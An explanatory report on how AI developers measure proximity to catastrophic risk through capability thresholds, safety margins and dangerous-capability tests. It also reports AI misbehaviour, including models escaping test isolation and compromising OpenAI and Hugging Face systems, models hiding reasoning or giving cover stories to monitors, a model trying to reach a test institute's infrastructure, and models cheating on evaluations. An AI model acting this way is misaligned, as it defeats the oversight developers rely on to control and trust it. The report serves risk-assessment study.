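# How AI developers can judge how close they are to catastrophic risk from their own progress

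## What does it mean to be close to catastrophic risk?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train some of the most capable AI models of their time, such as Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google. These companies accept that a sufficiently capable model could help cause a very large disaster, and they have published policies on what they will do as their models approach that point. To follow such a policy, a company has to judge how close its models are to that point. It has evidence that outsiders lack, because it tests its models before release, knows how fast its own research is moving, and employs people who work with the newest systems every day. Interpreting that evidence is harder than collecting it, partly because "catastrophic" and "close" can each mean several things.

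### What counts as a catastrophe

Two very different standards for catastrophic risk are in use. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on transparency for AI developers, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with this law and with European rules, uses almost the same figures but counts only deaths toward the 50. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rulebook for dangerous models, sets a much higher threshold and reserves the term for the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".

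A bad industrial accident can kill 50 people, so a company could truthfully say it is close to catastrophic risk in the legal sense but far from it in Anthropic's sense. Outsiders therefore learn little from a verdict that leaves out the scale of harm. The difference matters less in practice, because developers watch for much the same abilities in their models.

### The main routes

One way a model could contribute to a catastrophe is by giving people who want to build a weapon of mass destruction the skills they lack. Anthropic distinguishes two cases. In the first, a model significantly helps someone with roughly an undergraduate science degree make a known chemical or biological weapon. In the second, a well-funded team uses a model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, to develop a new weapon that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more. OpenAI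 prioritizes biology in its testing because the potential harm is greatest there. Nuclear weapons also require fissile material and specialized equipment, which a chatbot cannot provide.

Large cyberattacks are another route to catastrophe. A model that can find unknown flaws in software and write the code to exploit them lets a small group carry out attacks that would otherwise take a large one. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, that its model Astra could already do this across many well-protected systems, given the right tools and access, without a person guiding each step. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws first, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which they may have the advantage.

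Loss of control does not require a malicious person. OpenAI defines it as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For now, Anthropic is most concerned about AI systems that do much of the work inside AI companies, because they could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence staff use to judge whether a model is safe. A small case of lost control came to light in the summer of 2026. OpenAI says that during internal cybersecurity tests, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

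The last route is AI that speeds up its own development. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do most of the work of building better AI systems, so each improvement can speed up the next. Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means and why some fear it*, notes that reaching this point would not be dangerous in itself. It matters because it could bring the other dangers forward and leave less time to prepare for them. Researchers disagree about whether progress would keep accelerating or reach limits.

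In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's new code, compared with only a few percent before early 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). By September, Scribner reports, the company estimated that AI was leading about 26 percent of its research and development work and collaborating on 90 percent. Critics answer that such numbers mostly measure the automation of coding. The gap between 80 and 26 percent gives them some support, since AI can write code for work it doesn't lead.

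The official lists differ slightly from these four routes. California's definition covers weapons, loss of control, and cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, but does not list self-improvement separately. OpenAI includes self-improvement under loss of control and adds the manipulation of public opinion, though its methods for assessing that risk are still at an early stage.

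### How developers make a frontier model

A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, and the training program adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions to make later ones more accurate. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts at the end of this stage. A pretrained model has a great deal of knowledge but is not yet very useful for doing work.

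Developers next train the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a program or proving a theorem, and the training program rewards success, which strengthens whatever led to it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) names reinforcement learning as one of the techniques behind the recent rapid gains in capability. A known side effect is that the model learns to cheat if cheating earns the reward.

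Progress from one model to the next comes from computing power and algorithmic improvement. Computing power is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. California's law applies to models that took more than 10^26 operations, counting both pretraining and later stages. Algorithmic improvement means finding methods that get the same ability out of fewer operations. The two gains multiply, so in Anthropic's example, a company that triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods has achieved a ninefold "effective scaleup". More computing power takes chips and electricity, but better methods come from research, so AI that can do research can contribute to its own development.

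OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes three stages that a finished model goes through. During research, the model runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Staff then begin to use it, while the company tests whether it behaves as intended and monitors it closely. Finally, the company releases it to the public, with protections against misuse by large numbers of people. These stages take time, and the developer can work on its next model in the meantime, so its best internal model is usually more capable than anything it sells.

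Mills, drawing on more than two dozen sources, reported that in late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both held unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician had used one of these models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The gap existed partly because both companies had struggled to make the models safe enough to release. Some people in the field were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal permanently, which would make public models an even poorer guide to what AI can do.

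Holding a model back from release removes only some of its dangers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay by a nonprofit that tests AI systems, lists three that remain: somebody may steal the weights, an employee may misuse the model, or a model with goals its makers did not intend may do damage from inside the company, possibly even during training. METR adds that training a model is harder to undo than releasing it, because a company can withdraw a public model, but a thief can take the weights for as long as the company has them. The Hugging Face incident is evidence of at least the third danger, since the models did their damage during a company's own tests. A developer therefore has to start from its best internal model when it judges how close it is to catastrophe.

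Outside scrutiny only partly covers models that developers use internally. California requires developers to publish a report when they make a new frontier model available to others. Large developers also send the state's emergency office a summary of risks from internal use, by default every three months, but the public has no right to see it. Some organizations are moving toward earlier checks. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analyzed publicly. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have to document its safety argument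 before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run.

### The three parts of closeness

How close a developer is to catastrophic risk depends on how far its best model is from having dangerous abilities, how soon that gap will close, and the state of its safeguards. Safeguards are measures meant to keep dangerous abilities from causing harm, such as filters that block requests for help with weapons, monitoring of what AI agents do, and security against theft.

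Two imaginary developers, North and South, have equally capable models, and each is an 81-fold effective scaleup away from a dangerous one. North increases its effective scale ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, so it gets there in two years (9 × 9 = 81). South has automated much of its research and makes two years' progress in one, so it gets there in twelve months. Each company needs eighteen months to finish its safeguards. North will be ready six months early and South six months late, though testing both models today would show no difference between them. If South had finished its safeguards last year, it would be better prepared than North despite having less time. Real cases are much less clear, because nobody knows the true size of the gap and dangerous abilities need not grow in step with effective scale.

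The earliest of these policies already required safeguards to keep up with capabilities. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, recounts that the first version of Anthropic's policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each one required. The policy committed the company to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Once OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the company's highest threshold for cyber ability, the remaining question was whether the safeguards were good enough.

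The parts also affect one another. Monitoring has relied heavily on reading the reasoning that models write out before they act. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or give a cover story. If they are right, making a model more capable can weaken a developer's safeguards even if the developer relaxes none of its rules.

### Signals, early and late

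Developers have six main kinds of internal evidence about their position:

- Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model can do something that would contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping to make a biological weapon.
- Capability indices combine the results of many standard tests into one score, so that staff can follow general progress from model to model.
- Pretraining loss gives an early reading of a new model's quality, before reinforcement learning has begun.
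- Measures of research speed estimate how much faster researchers work with AI, or how much faster the company's models are improving than they used to.
- Staff reports gather what employees say about how useful, and how worrying, they find the newest models.
- Incidents are the occasions when a model actually does something harmful or forbidden.

Leading signals change before a dangerous ability arrives, while lagging signals change only once it exists. Pretraining loss and research speed are mostly leading, and incidents are mostly lagging. A dangerous-capability test can be either, depending on its difficulty. An easier test that models pass on the way to the dangerous level gives early warning, while a test of the dangerous ability itself can only confirm that a model already has it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated August 18, 2026, cited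 one signal of each kind. The lagging signal was the Hugging Face incident. The leading signal was preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the company's critical threshold for cyber ability. This evidence gave little warning, since OpenAI confirmed the finding two weeks later.

Signals can fail by giving a false alarm or by missing a danger. In a false alarm, the signal goes off when danger is not near, and the developer delays a harmless model or adds protection it did not need. A warning is missed when a model gains the dangerous ability without setting off any signal. Setting the alarm to go off at a lower level of ability reduces missed warnings but causes more false alarms. OpenAI leans toward false alarms, and has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It also treats the result of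 a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts and tools may later draw out more.

That seems the right way to lean when the harms are this large, but false alarms cause problems beyond delay. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections may set the pace. People can also stop believing warnings. Anthropic cautioned in June 2026 that recursive self-improvement might come sooner than most institutions were prepared for, only days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Stokel-Walker that he did not believe the warning was a genuine call to slow down.

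## Where have developers drawn the line, and how much margin does it leave?

A developer that prefers false alarms to missed warnings still has to decide what level of AI ability should trigger a warning. A capability threshold is a level of ability, stated in advance, at which the developer says risk rises enough to require stronger safeguards. An early warning threshold is set lower, to give the developer time to act before AI reaches the capability threshold. The safety margin is the distance between the two thresholds, measured in capability or time.

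Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish capability thresholds. The current ones are in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was replacing its framework, but the company still used the 2025 definitions to rate Astra in September.

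| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Known weapons: significant help to people with basic technical training. New weapons: a substitute for scarce, world-leading experts | High: meaningful help to novices making known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle without people | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
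| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without people, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, or progress runs at twice its earlier pace because of AI | High: equivalent to a strong mid-career engineer as assistant to every researcher. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Acceleration: progress substantially faster than historical rates. Automation: could replace any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at similar cost |

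OpenAI built its levels around a standard of catastrophe that falls between California's and Anthropic's. It covers events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The companies also measure a model's help with weapons against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for new weapons, with a world that has only the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline is useful because a company that compared each model only with the previous one might not notice that many small increases had added up to a large one.

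Crossing a line has different consequences at each company. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model rated High, and during development as well for one rated Critical. Its rule for Critical models is to "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards. Google DeepMind must find the remaining risk of misuse acceptable before it releases a model to outsiders, but it can keep developing the model as long as the weights are adequately secured. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow the recommendations if competitors don't.

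Anthropic's column surprisingly has no cyber threshold. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described an emerging consensus on core cyber thresholds. Anthropic has revised its policy five times since the start of 2026 without adding one.

### Thresholds that models have reached

OpenAI has been the most explicit about its models crossing risk thresholds. It released its first model with a High cyber rating in February 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and it confirmed that rating on September 1.

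OpenAI gave several grounds. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen the answers in its training data, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious browser-engine flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this version than its predecessor, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built a browser attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a file, and it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of the operating system.

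This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability. But the definition requires success against "many" critical systems, which the results don't establish on their own, so OpenAI's staff had to judge how far the results would carry over to other targets. The technology site Notebookcheck reported that Astra stayed at High for biological and chemical risk.

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold before its critical levels. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber ability but not the critical level. Anthropic leaves its verdicts to its periodic risk reports, but its policy commits it to maintaining its protections against known chemical and biological weapons. These include filters that block dangerous requests, controls on who gets exemptions, and rewards for people who find ways around the filters.

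### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has the most detailed definition in the table, and a model can meet it in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could fully replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five.

The second is "dramatic acceleration". It applies if Anthropic sees, or expects to see, the combined capabilities of its models improve at double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

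Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If the company normally achieves a ninefold effective scaleup each year, it would have to achieve about an 81-fold scaleup in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because people who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same chips to run their experiments.

In July 2026, Anthropic settled a harder case, in which AI tools double the pace of research while good ideas become scarce enough to halve it, so overall progress stays constant. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, even though progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, because a constant trend gives no particular reason to expect a takeoff.

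That reasoning fits the threshold's stated purpose, which is to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. But it makes crossing the threshold depend on a constraint that might go away. If a chip shortage were slowing progress and then ended, the overall pace could double even if the models had gained no new abilities, and the company would get its warning late.

### A proposal with an earlier alarm

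*How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) proposes a scheme that gives more warning. It is a rough research note by Tom Davidson, published by Forethought, an organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Davidson considers only software progress, meaning gains from better algorithms, data, prompts and tools without additional computing power. He sets the danger level at AI that could make a lab's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. If the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halved every twelve months in that period, it would halve every four months at the danger level, falling to an eighth in a year.

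The warning goes off when a lab makes three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, twice the old pace, and AI is plausibly the reason. Labs would measure their progress every two months. If the warning went off, they would pause development unless they already had very strong protections, such as security that could keep out a well-resourced state and monitoring that would stop AI systems from tampering with the training of their successors.

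This alarm works only if acceleration is gradual. A new model that took a lab from normal speed to triple speed would leave almost no time at double speed, so Davidson adds a test of what a model can do on its own. A lab might choose ten AI research tasks and argue that a model unable to complete five of them could not greatly speed up research. The test is good enough if it is hard to imagine a model failing it and still tripling the pace, even if it doesn't measure the speedup. If a model passes but the lab doubts it is dangerous, a few employees could use it in a controlled trial while development stays paused.

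Anthropic's doubling is of overall progress, while Davidson's is of software progress alone. In Anthropic's ninefold year, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple. Doubling that pace means fitting two such years into one, for 81-fold growth. If computing power still only triples, methods must become 27 times more efficient, which is three years of software progress in one and matches Davidson's danger level. At Davidson's warning level, software progress doubles, so methods become nine times more efficient. Total growth is then 27-fold, which is only one and a half times the old pace of overall progress.

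On these numbers, acceleration would reach Anthropic's threshold when Davidson's safety margin is already gone. The comparison is rough, since the two schemes use different baseline periods and Anthropic can also act on acceleration that it expects but has not yet observed. Anthropic concedes in its policy that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, may be sensible.

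### How a safety margin works

Suppose capability doubles every four months on some agreed scale, and the warning threshold is half the dangerous level. A model line that crosses the threshold today will be dangerous in four months, but the developer finds out only at its next test. If the developer tests every two months and the crossing happens just after a test, it will have two months left when it finds out. If the crossing is equally likely at any point between tests, the developer will have three months left on average.

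If progress were twice as fast, with capability doubling every two months, the same gap would last two months instead of four. In the worst case, the model would already be dangerous by the time a test revealed the warning. Even continuous testing would leave only two months.

The time a developer can count on is the number of doublings in the gap times the doubling time, minus the interval between tests. A company that needs six months to finish its safeguards and tests every two months therefore needs a gap worth eight months, which is two doublings at the slower pace and four at the faster one. The same capability margin gives less time when progress accelerates, and thresholds for AI research are meant to detect that acceleration.

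Averaging also delays the alarm. Davidson chose a long window of 18 months so that a lucky stretch would not set it off. Suppose a lab's software progress rises steadily from its normal pace to triple over two years. Its average over the previous 18 months reaches double only in month 21, when the current pace is already 2.75 times normal. The lab then has three months before its pace reaches the danger level of triple, or as little as one if it has just missed a measurement. When AI is very likely the cause, Davidson allows a six-month window, in which a year's worth of progress sets off the alarm. In the same example, that would happen in month 15, nine months before the danger level.

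The first version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold buffer in scaling between the models it tested and the dangerous level. At a ninefold effective scaleup per year, that buffer would last about ten months, and at double the pace about five. Anthropic (2026) reports in its log of changes to the policy that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, because its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It relied on rough predictions instead and dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. The company considered the risk minimal at the time but acknowledged that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

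Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds to flag when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The company can test more often if faster progress makes its "safety buffer" too small. This is the right principle, but the company gives no figure for the buffer. It may also move an alert threshold if a model triggers the alert while the company judges that model to be far from the critical level.

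OpenAI's High level serves partly as a warning for Critical, and Astra tested it in practice. About six months after the release of the first High cyber model, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, had pointed out that the company had yet to work out its response to Critical models. In August 2026 OpenAI was still tightening its controls, and it paused only the Astra work that did not meet them. It released the model with its *Safety overview* (2026) on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement, and much of the preparation took place in those last four weeks.

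### Limits on ability and limits on risk

A developer could instead set a risk threshold, which limits the harm itself. For example, it might require that its models have at most a one-in-10,000 chance per year of contributing to 1,000 deaths. This comes closer to what people care about, because two equally capable models can pose very different risks if one runs in a sealed laboratory and the other has a hundred million users.

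The risk a model adds is hard to estimate. Suppose ten groups a year would try to use a model to build a weapon, the model's help would raise each group's chance of success by one percentage point, and safeguards stop 99 percent of attempts. The model then adds about one expected success per thousand years. If safeguards stop only 90 percent, it adds about one per hundred years. A developer has little evidence for any of these inputs, but it can at least test what a model is able to do.

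In practice the companies use a capability threshold to decide when to look closely and a judgment about the remaining risk to decide whether to proceed. Google DeepMind asks whether that risk is "acceptable", and OpenAI whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it. Neither defines these terms with a probability. Google DeepMind also considers whether other companies' public models are as capable and less protected, in which case its own release adds less risk. Anthropic promises to assess the absolute risk of its models. If the argument that a model poses only a small *additional* risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

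Many capability thresholds are vague too. None of Google DeepMind's five critical levels contains a number. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April update, welcomed the framework's new lower levels but criticized its reliance on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. Anthropic has numbers for AI research, but admits that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It dropped predefined tests in 2024 because they might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger required. In February 2026 it added that showing a model had not reached its AI research threshold, as then worded, required more subjective assessments than it would like.

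A precise threshold can also be confirmed too late to be useful. OpenAI's definition of Critical self-improvement includes producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. By the time that pace had lasted three months, the company would already have made fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. It also names a leading indicator, a superhuman research agent, but gives no figure for it.

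### How the thresholds have changed

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in under three years. Some changes corrected mistakes. The first version treated a model's ability to survive and spread without human help as a reason for stronger safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic concluded that the level it had chosen was not dangerous enough, and made it a reason for further testing instead. Other changes loosened the rules on how far a model had to be from the next threshold. The May 2025 version let Anthropic keep its existing safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from that threshold. Since February 2026 the policy has relied on published arguments about risk, and more conditional commitments have replaced the company's earlier promise to pause if safeguards fell behind.

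The threshold for AI research has changed most often. Anthropic added it in 2024 and split it in two in 2025, with one level for automating entry-level research and another for dramatic acceleration. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April the company clarified that this meant progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity, and in July it excluded cases where overall progress is constant. Both clarifications are reasonable given the threshold's purpose, but they rule out situations that a reader of the February text could have counted as a crossing. Because Anthropic narrowed the threshold while its models were taking on more of its research, outsiders have less reason to trust it.

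OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved in different directions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explained the 2025 change to two levels, High and Critical, and the removal of persuasion from the framework. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google DeepMind was adding harmful manipulation to its own. In April 2026 Google DeepMind introduced "tracked capability levels" for harms that are significant but less than severe. One applies when a model is stealthy enough, and aware enough of its own situation, that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. This lets the company start assessing the risk earlier, though still without a numerical test.

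### What the law requires

California's SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds but requires them to explain the choice. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic capabilities. It must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new text with a justification. With each new frontier model, it must publish a report summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk and the part outsiders played in them. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law does not require developers to forecast when a model will cross the next threshold.

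Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety chapter covers four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each, a signatory must define measurable risk levels based on capabilities, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must also estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest level reached so far, and state its assumptions. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. METR (2025) turned the chapter into an example framework that companies can adapt, which covers the process from identifying risks to deciding whether they are acceptable.

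Companies send these forecasts to the EU's AI Office, and have to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The Code also requires a safety margin when a company decides that a risk is acceptable. The company chooses the size of the margin, but it has to allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that don't show the model's full ability, and safeguards that work less well than expected.

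A company can also keep legal compliance separate from its own thresholds. OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework and its framework for the California and EU rules may define catastrophic risk differently, so a model that crosses a threshold under one does not necessarily cross a threshold under the other.

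## Can tests of dangerous capabilities show how far away danger is?

A safety margin is useful only if the developer knows how capable its best model is today. Developers learn this mostly from dangerous-capability tests. These tests can show that a model has reached a given level, but they are much worse at showing how far a model is from reaching it.

### From a threat to a verdict

Testers start with a threat scenario, which describes who might cause harm, how, and what currently stops them. They then choose a harmless proxy task that needs similar skills, because they can't have people build weapons to see whether a model helps. Next they draw out the model's full ability with prompts, tools, extra training and computing time, a step called elicitation. Graders score the result, and staff compare the score with a cut-off if they have set one. Finally, someone has to judge whether the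 evidence as a whole puts the model over a capability threshold.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 followed these steps for new biological weapons. In the scenario, a team uses the model in place of a world-leading specialist. For one proxy task, teams of experts worked with the model on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results in its review of the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no team's report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of small changes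 to existing work.

Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what higher number would have changed that conclusion. This makes it hard to judge how close the model is to the threshold. The estimated time saved nearly doubled between the two models, while feasibility was still at 3 or below, and it isn't clear which matters more. The teams also reported significant problems with the tools around the model, so better tools might raise the scores without any change to the model.

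By contrast, one of OpenAI's cyber tests of Astra was too easy. OpenAI was assessing whether the model could break into well-defended systems without human help, and it used ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks, as one proxy. Astra got a perfect score, so the test could not show how much harder a task the model could have managed. OpenAI learned more from its tests on newer flaws and hardened software. Staff again had to make the final judgment without a numerical cut-off.

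### Why a score is a lower bound

A model that completes a task honestly can do at least that much, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have an ability the testers didn't bring out. A low score can therefore make danger seem much further away than it is. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. On a test called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of one type of memory flaw. Another project then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and organizes its work, and the model exploited 71 percent of the flaws on its first attempt and 100 percent when it could try several times.

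A pass can mislead too, because models sometimes cheat. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a monitor to detect cheating in its capability tests, but warns that it may miss some cases. A setup mistake made one of AISI's cyber tests impossible to solve, and the model taking it tried to reach the institute's testing infrastructure from an outside service. If an attempt like that succeeds unnoticed, the score overstates the skill being tested, though the attempt may itself be a reason for concern.

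### How testing falls behind

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, turn lower-bound reasoning into a mathematical model. They place danger on a single scale and call the AI system's true level *y*ₜ. Tests cover different parts of the scale, and *r*(*u*) is their sensitivity at level *u*, roughly the rate at which they detect dangerous abilities there. The developer's estimate is the highest level that any test detects. The model assumes that tests above the true level always come back negative, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some level *y* is

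exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y* to *y*ₜ.

If sensitivity is a constant *k*, this simplifies to exp(−*k*(*y*ₜ − *y*)). Setting *y* to the danger threshold gives the chance that a system already past the threshold has gone undetected. For a system two units past it, that chance is e⁻⁴, or about 2 percent, if *k* is 2, and e⁻¹, or about 37 percent, if *k* is 0.5. On average, the estimate is about 1/*k* below the true value, which is half a unit when *k* is 2 and two units when *k* is 0.5.

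The paper's illustration uses a danger scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5 and danger rising by one unit per time step. It compares two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. When the tests detect that danger has crossed the threshold, the better set does so half a step late on average and the weaker set one and a half steps late. The weaker set also has just under a 10 percent chance of never detecting the crossing. The researchers then assume that sensitivity collapses above level 6, as might happen if nobody had the resources to write harder tests. The chance of missing the crossing rises to about 10 percent for the better set and 40 percent for the weaker one. If the threshold is in the poorly tested region, the chance is over 80 percent for both.

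The numbers are invented, but developers can use the formula to set early warning thresholds. To be 95 percent sure of detecting that a model has passed the warning level before it becomes dangerous, a developer needs to set that level about 3/*k* below the dangerous one, because e⁻³ is about 5 percent. That gap is 1.5 units with a *k* of 2 and 6 units with a *k* of 0.5. The developer needs a further margin to allow time to finish safeguards.

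Bova and colleagues think the tests' sensitivity is likely to fall as AI gets more dangerous, because competition leaves developers less time and money for new tests. Tests funded early work well for a while, and their estimates may become more accurate, until models' capabilities exceed what the tests can measure and the error suddenly grows. The period just before this happens is especially risky because the danger seems well understood. Staff working to a deadline may also dismiss a true warning as a false alarm and focus on justifying that decision.

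The researchers advise dividing the testing budget between abilities close to the current frontier and much more dangerous ones. If a developer tests only near the frontier, it builds each new estimate on earlier ones that were already too low, and if it tests only at the danger threshold, it can't see models approaching it. However, a real company can't use this scheme to find its value of *k*. The researchers found it hard to infer sensitivity from published tests of OpenAI's o1 and other models. The scheme also puts dangers on a single scale, which real dangers don't fit, and leaves out false positives.

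### Can a failed test show that a model is safe?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that behavioral tests, however thorough, cannot set an upper bound on a model's ability. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has found everything a model can do. A model that narrowly fails several component tasks might also learn the missing parts from material in its prompt.

They see more hope for assessing misuse, because testers only need to draw out more of a model's ability than an attacker could. A developer can give its testers a version without safety training and let them train it further for the dangerous task. That advantage disappears if somebody steals the weights. The standard is higher for a model acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no human tester found.

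Early warnings have a similar weakness, because a single breakthrough may produce the dangerous ability at the same time as its easier precursor. Even very frequent testing would then give no warning.

A good reply to the argument about upper bounds is that a safety decision needs strong evidence, not proof. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model is unable to cause serious cyber harm. The developer identifies ways the model could do harm, derives proxy tasks from them, and uses the model's failures on those tasks as evidence that it lacks the ability. The argument is most persuasive when the tasks are easier than a real attack and a necessary part of one. A model that can't exploit a simple, unprotected program, even after extra training for that task, is very unlikely to break into a hardened browser. Davidson's ten research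 tasks rely on the same logic.

When a model fails a test for a dangerous ability, the strength of the evidence that it lacks the ability depends on elicitation, meaning how well the testers draw out what the model can do. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its model has a dangerous ability. If the tests would reveal a real ability only half the time, the model's failure lowers that chance to 11 percent. If they would reveal it 95 percent of the time, the failure lowers the chance to just over 1 percent. A developer can check which detection rate is closer to its own by training a model to hide a known ability and asking a separate team to find it.

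Tests can support the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability as long as the model fails at easy tasks that the capability requires. They stop supporting that claim as models begin to pass the tests.

### From "cannot do it" to "cannot rule it out"

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated its existing cyber tests, scoring about 100 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking-competition problems. Later that year, Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench. Once a test of an easy skill is saturated, a developer can no longer use it to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and needs harder tasks, which take longer to build and grade.

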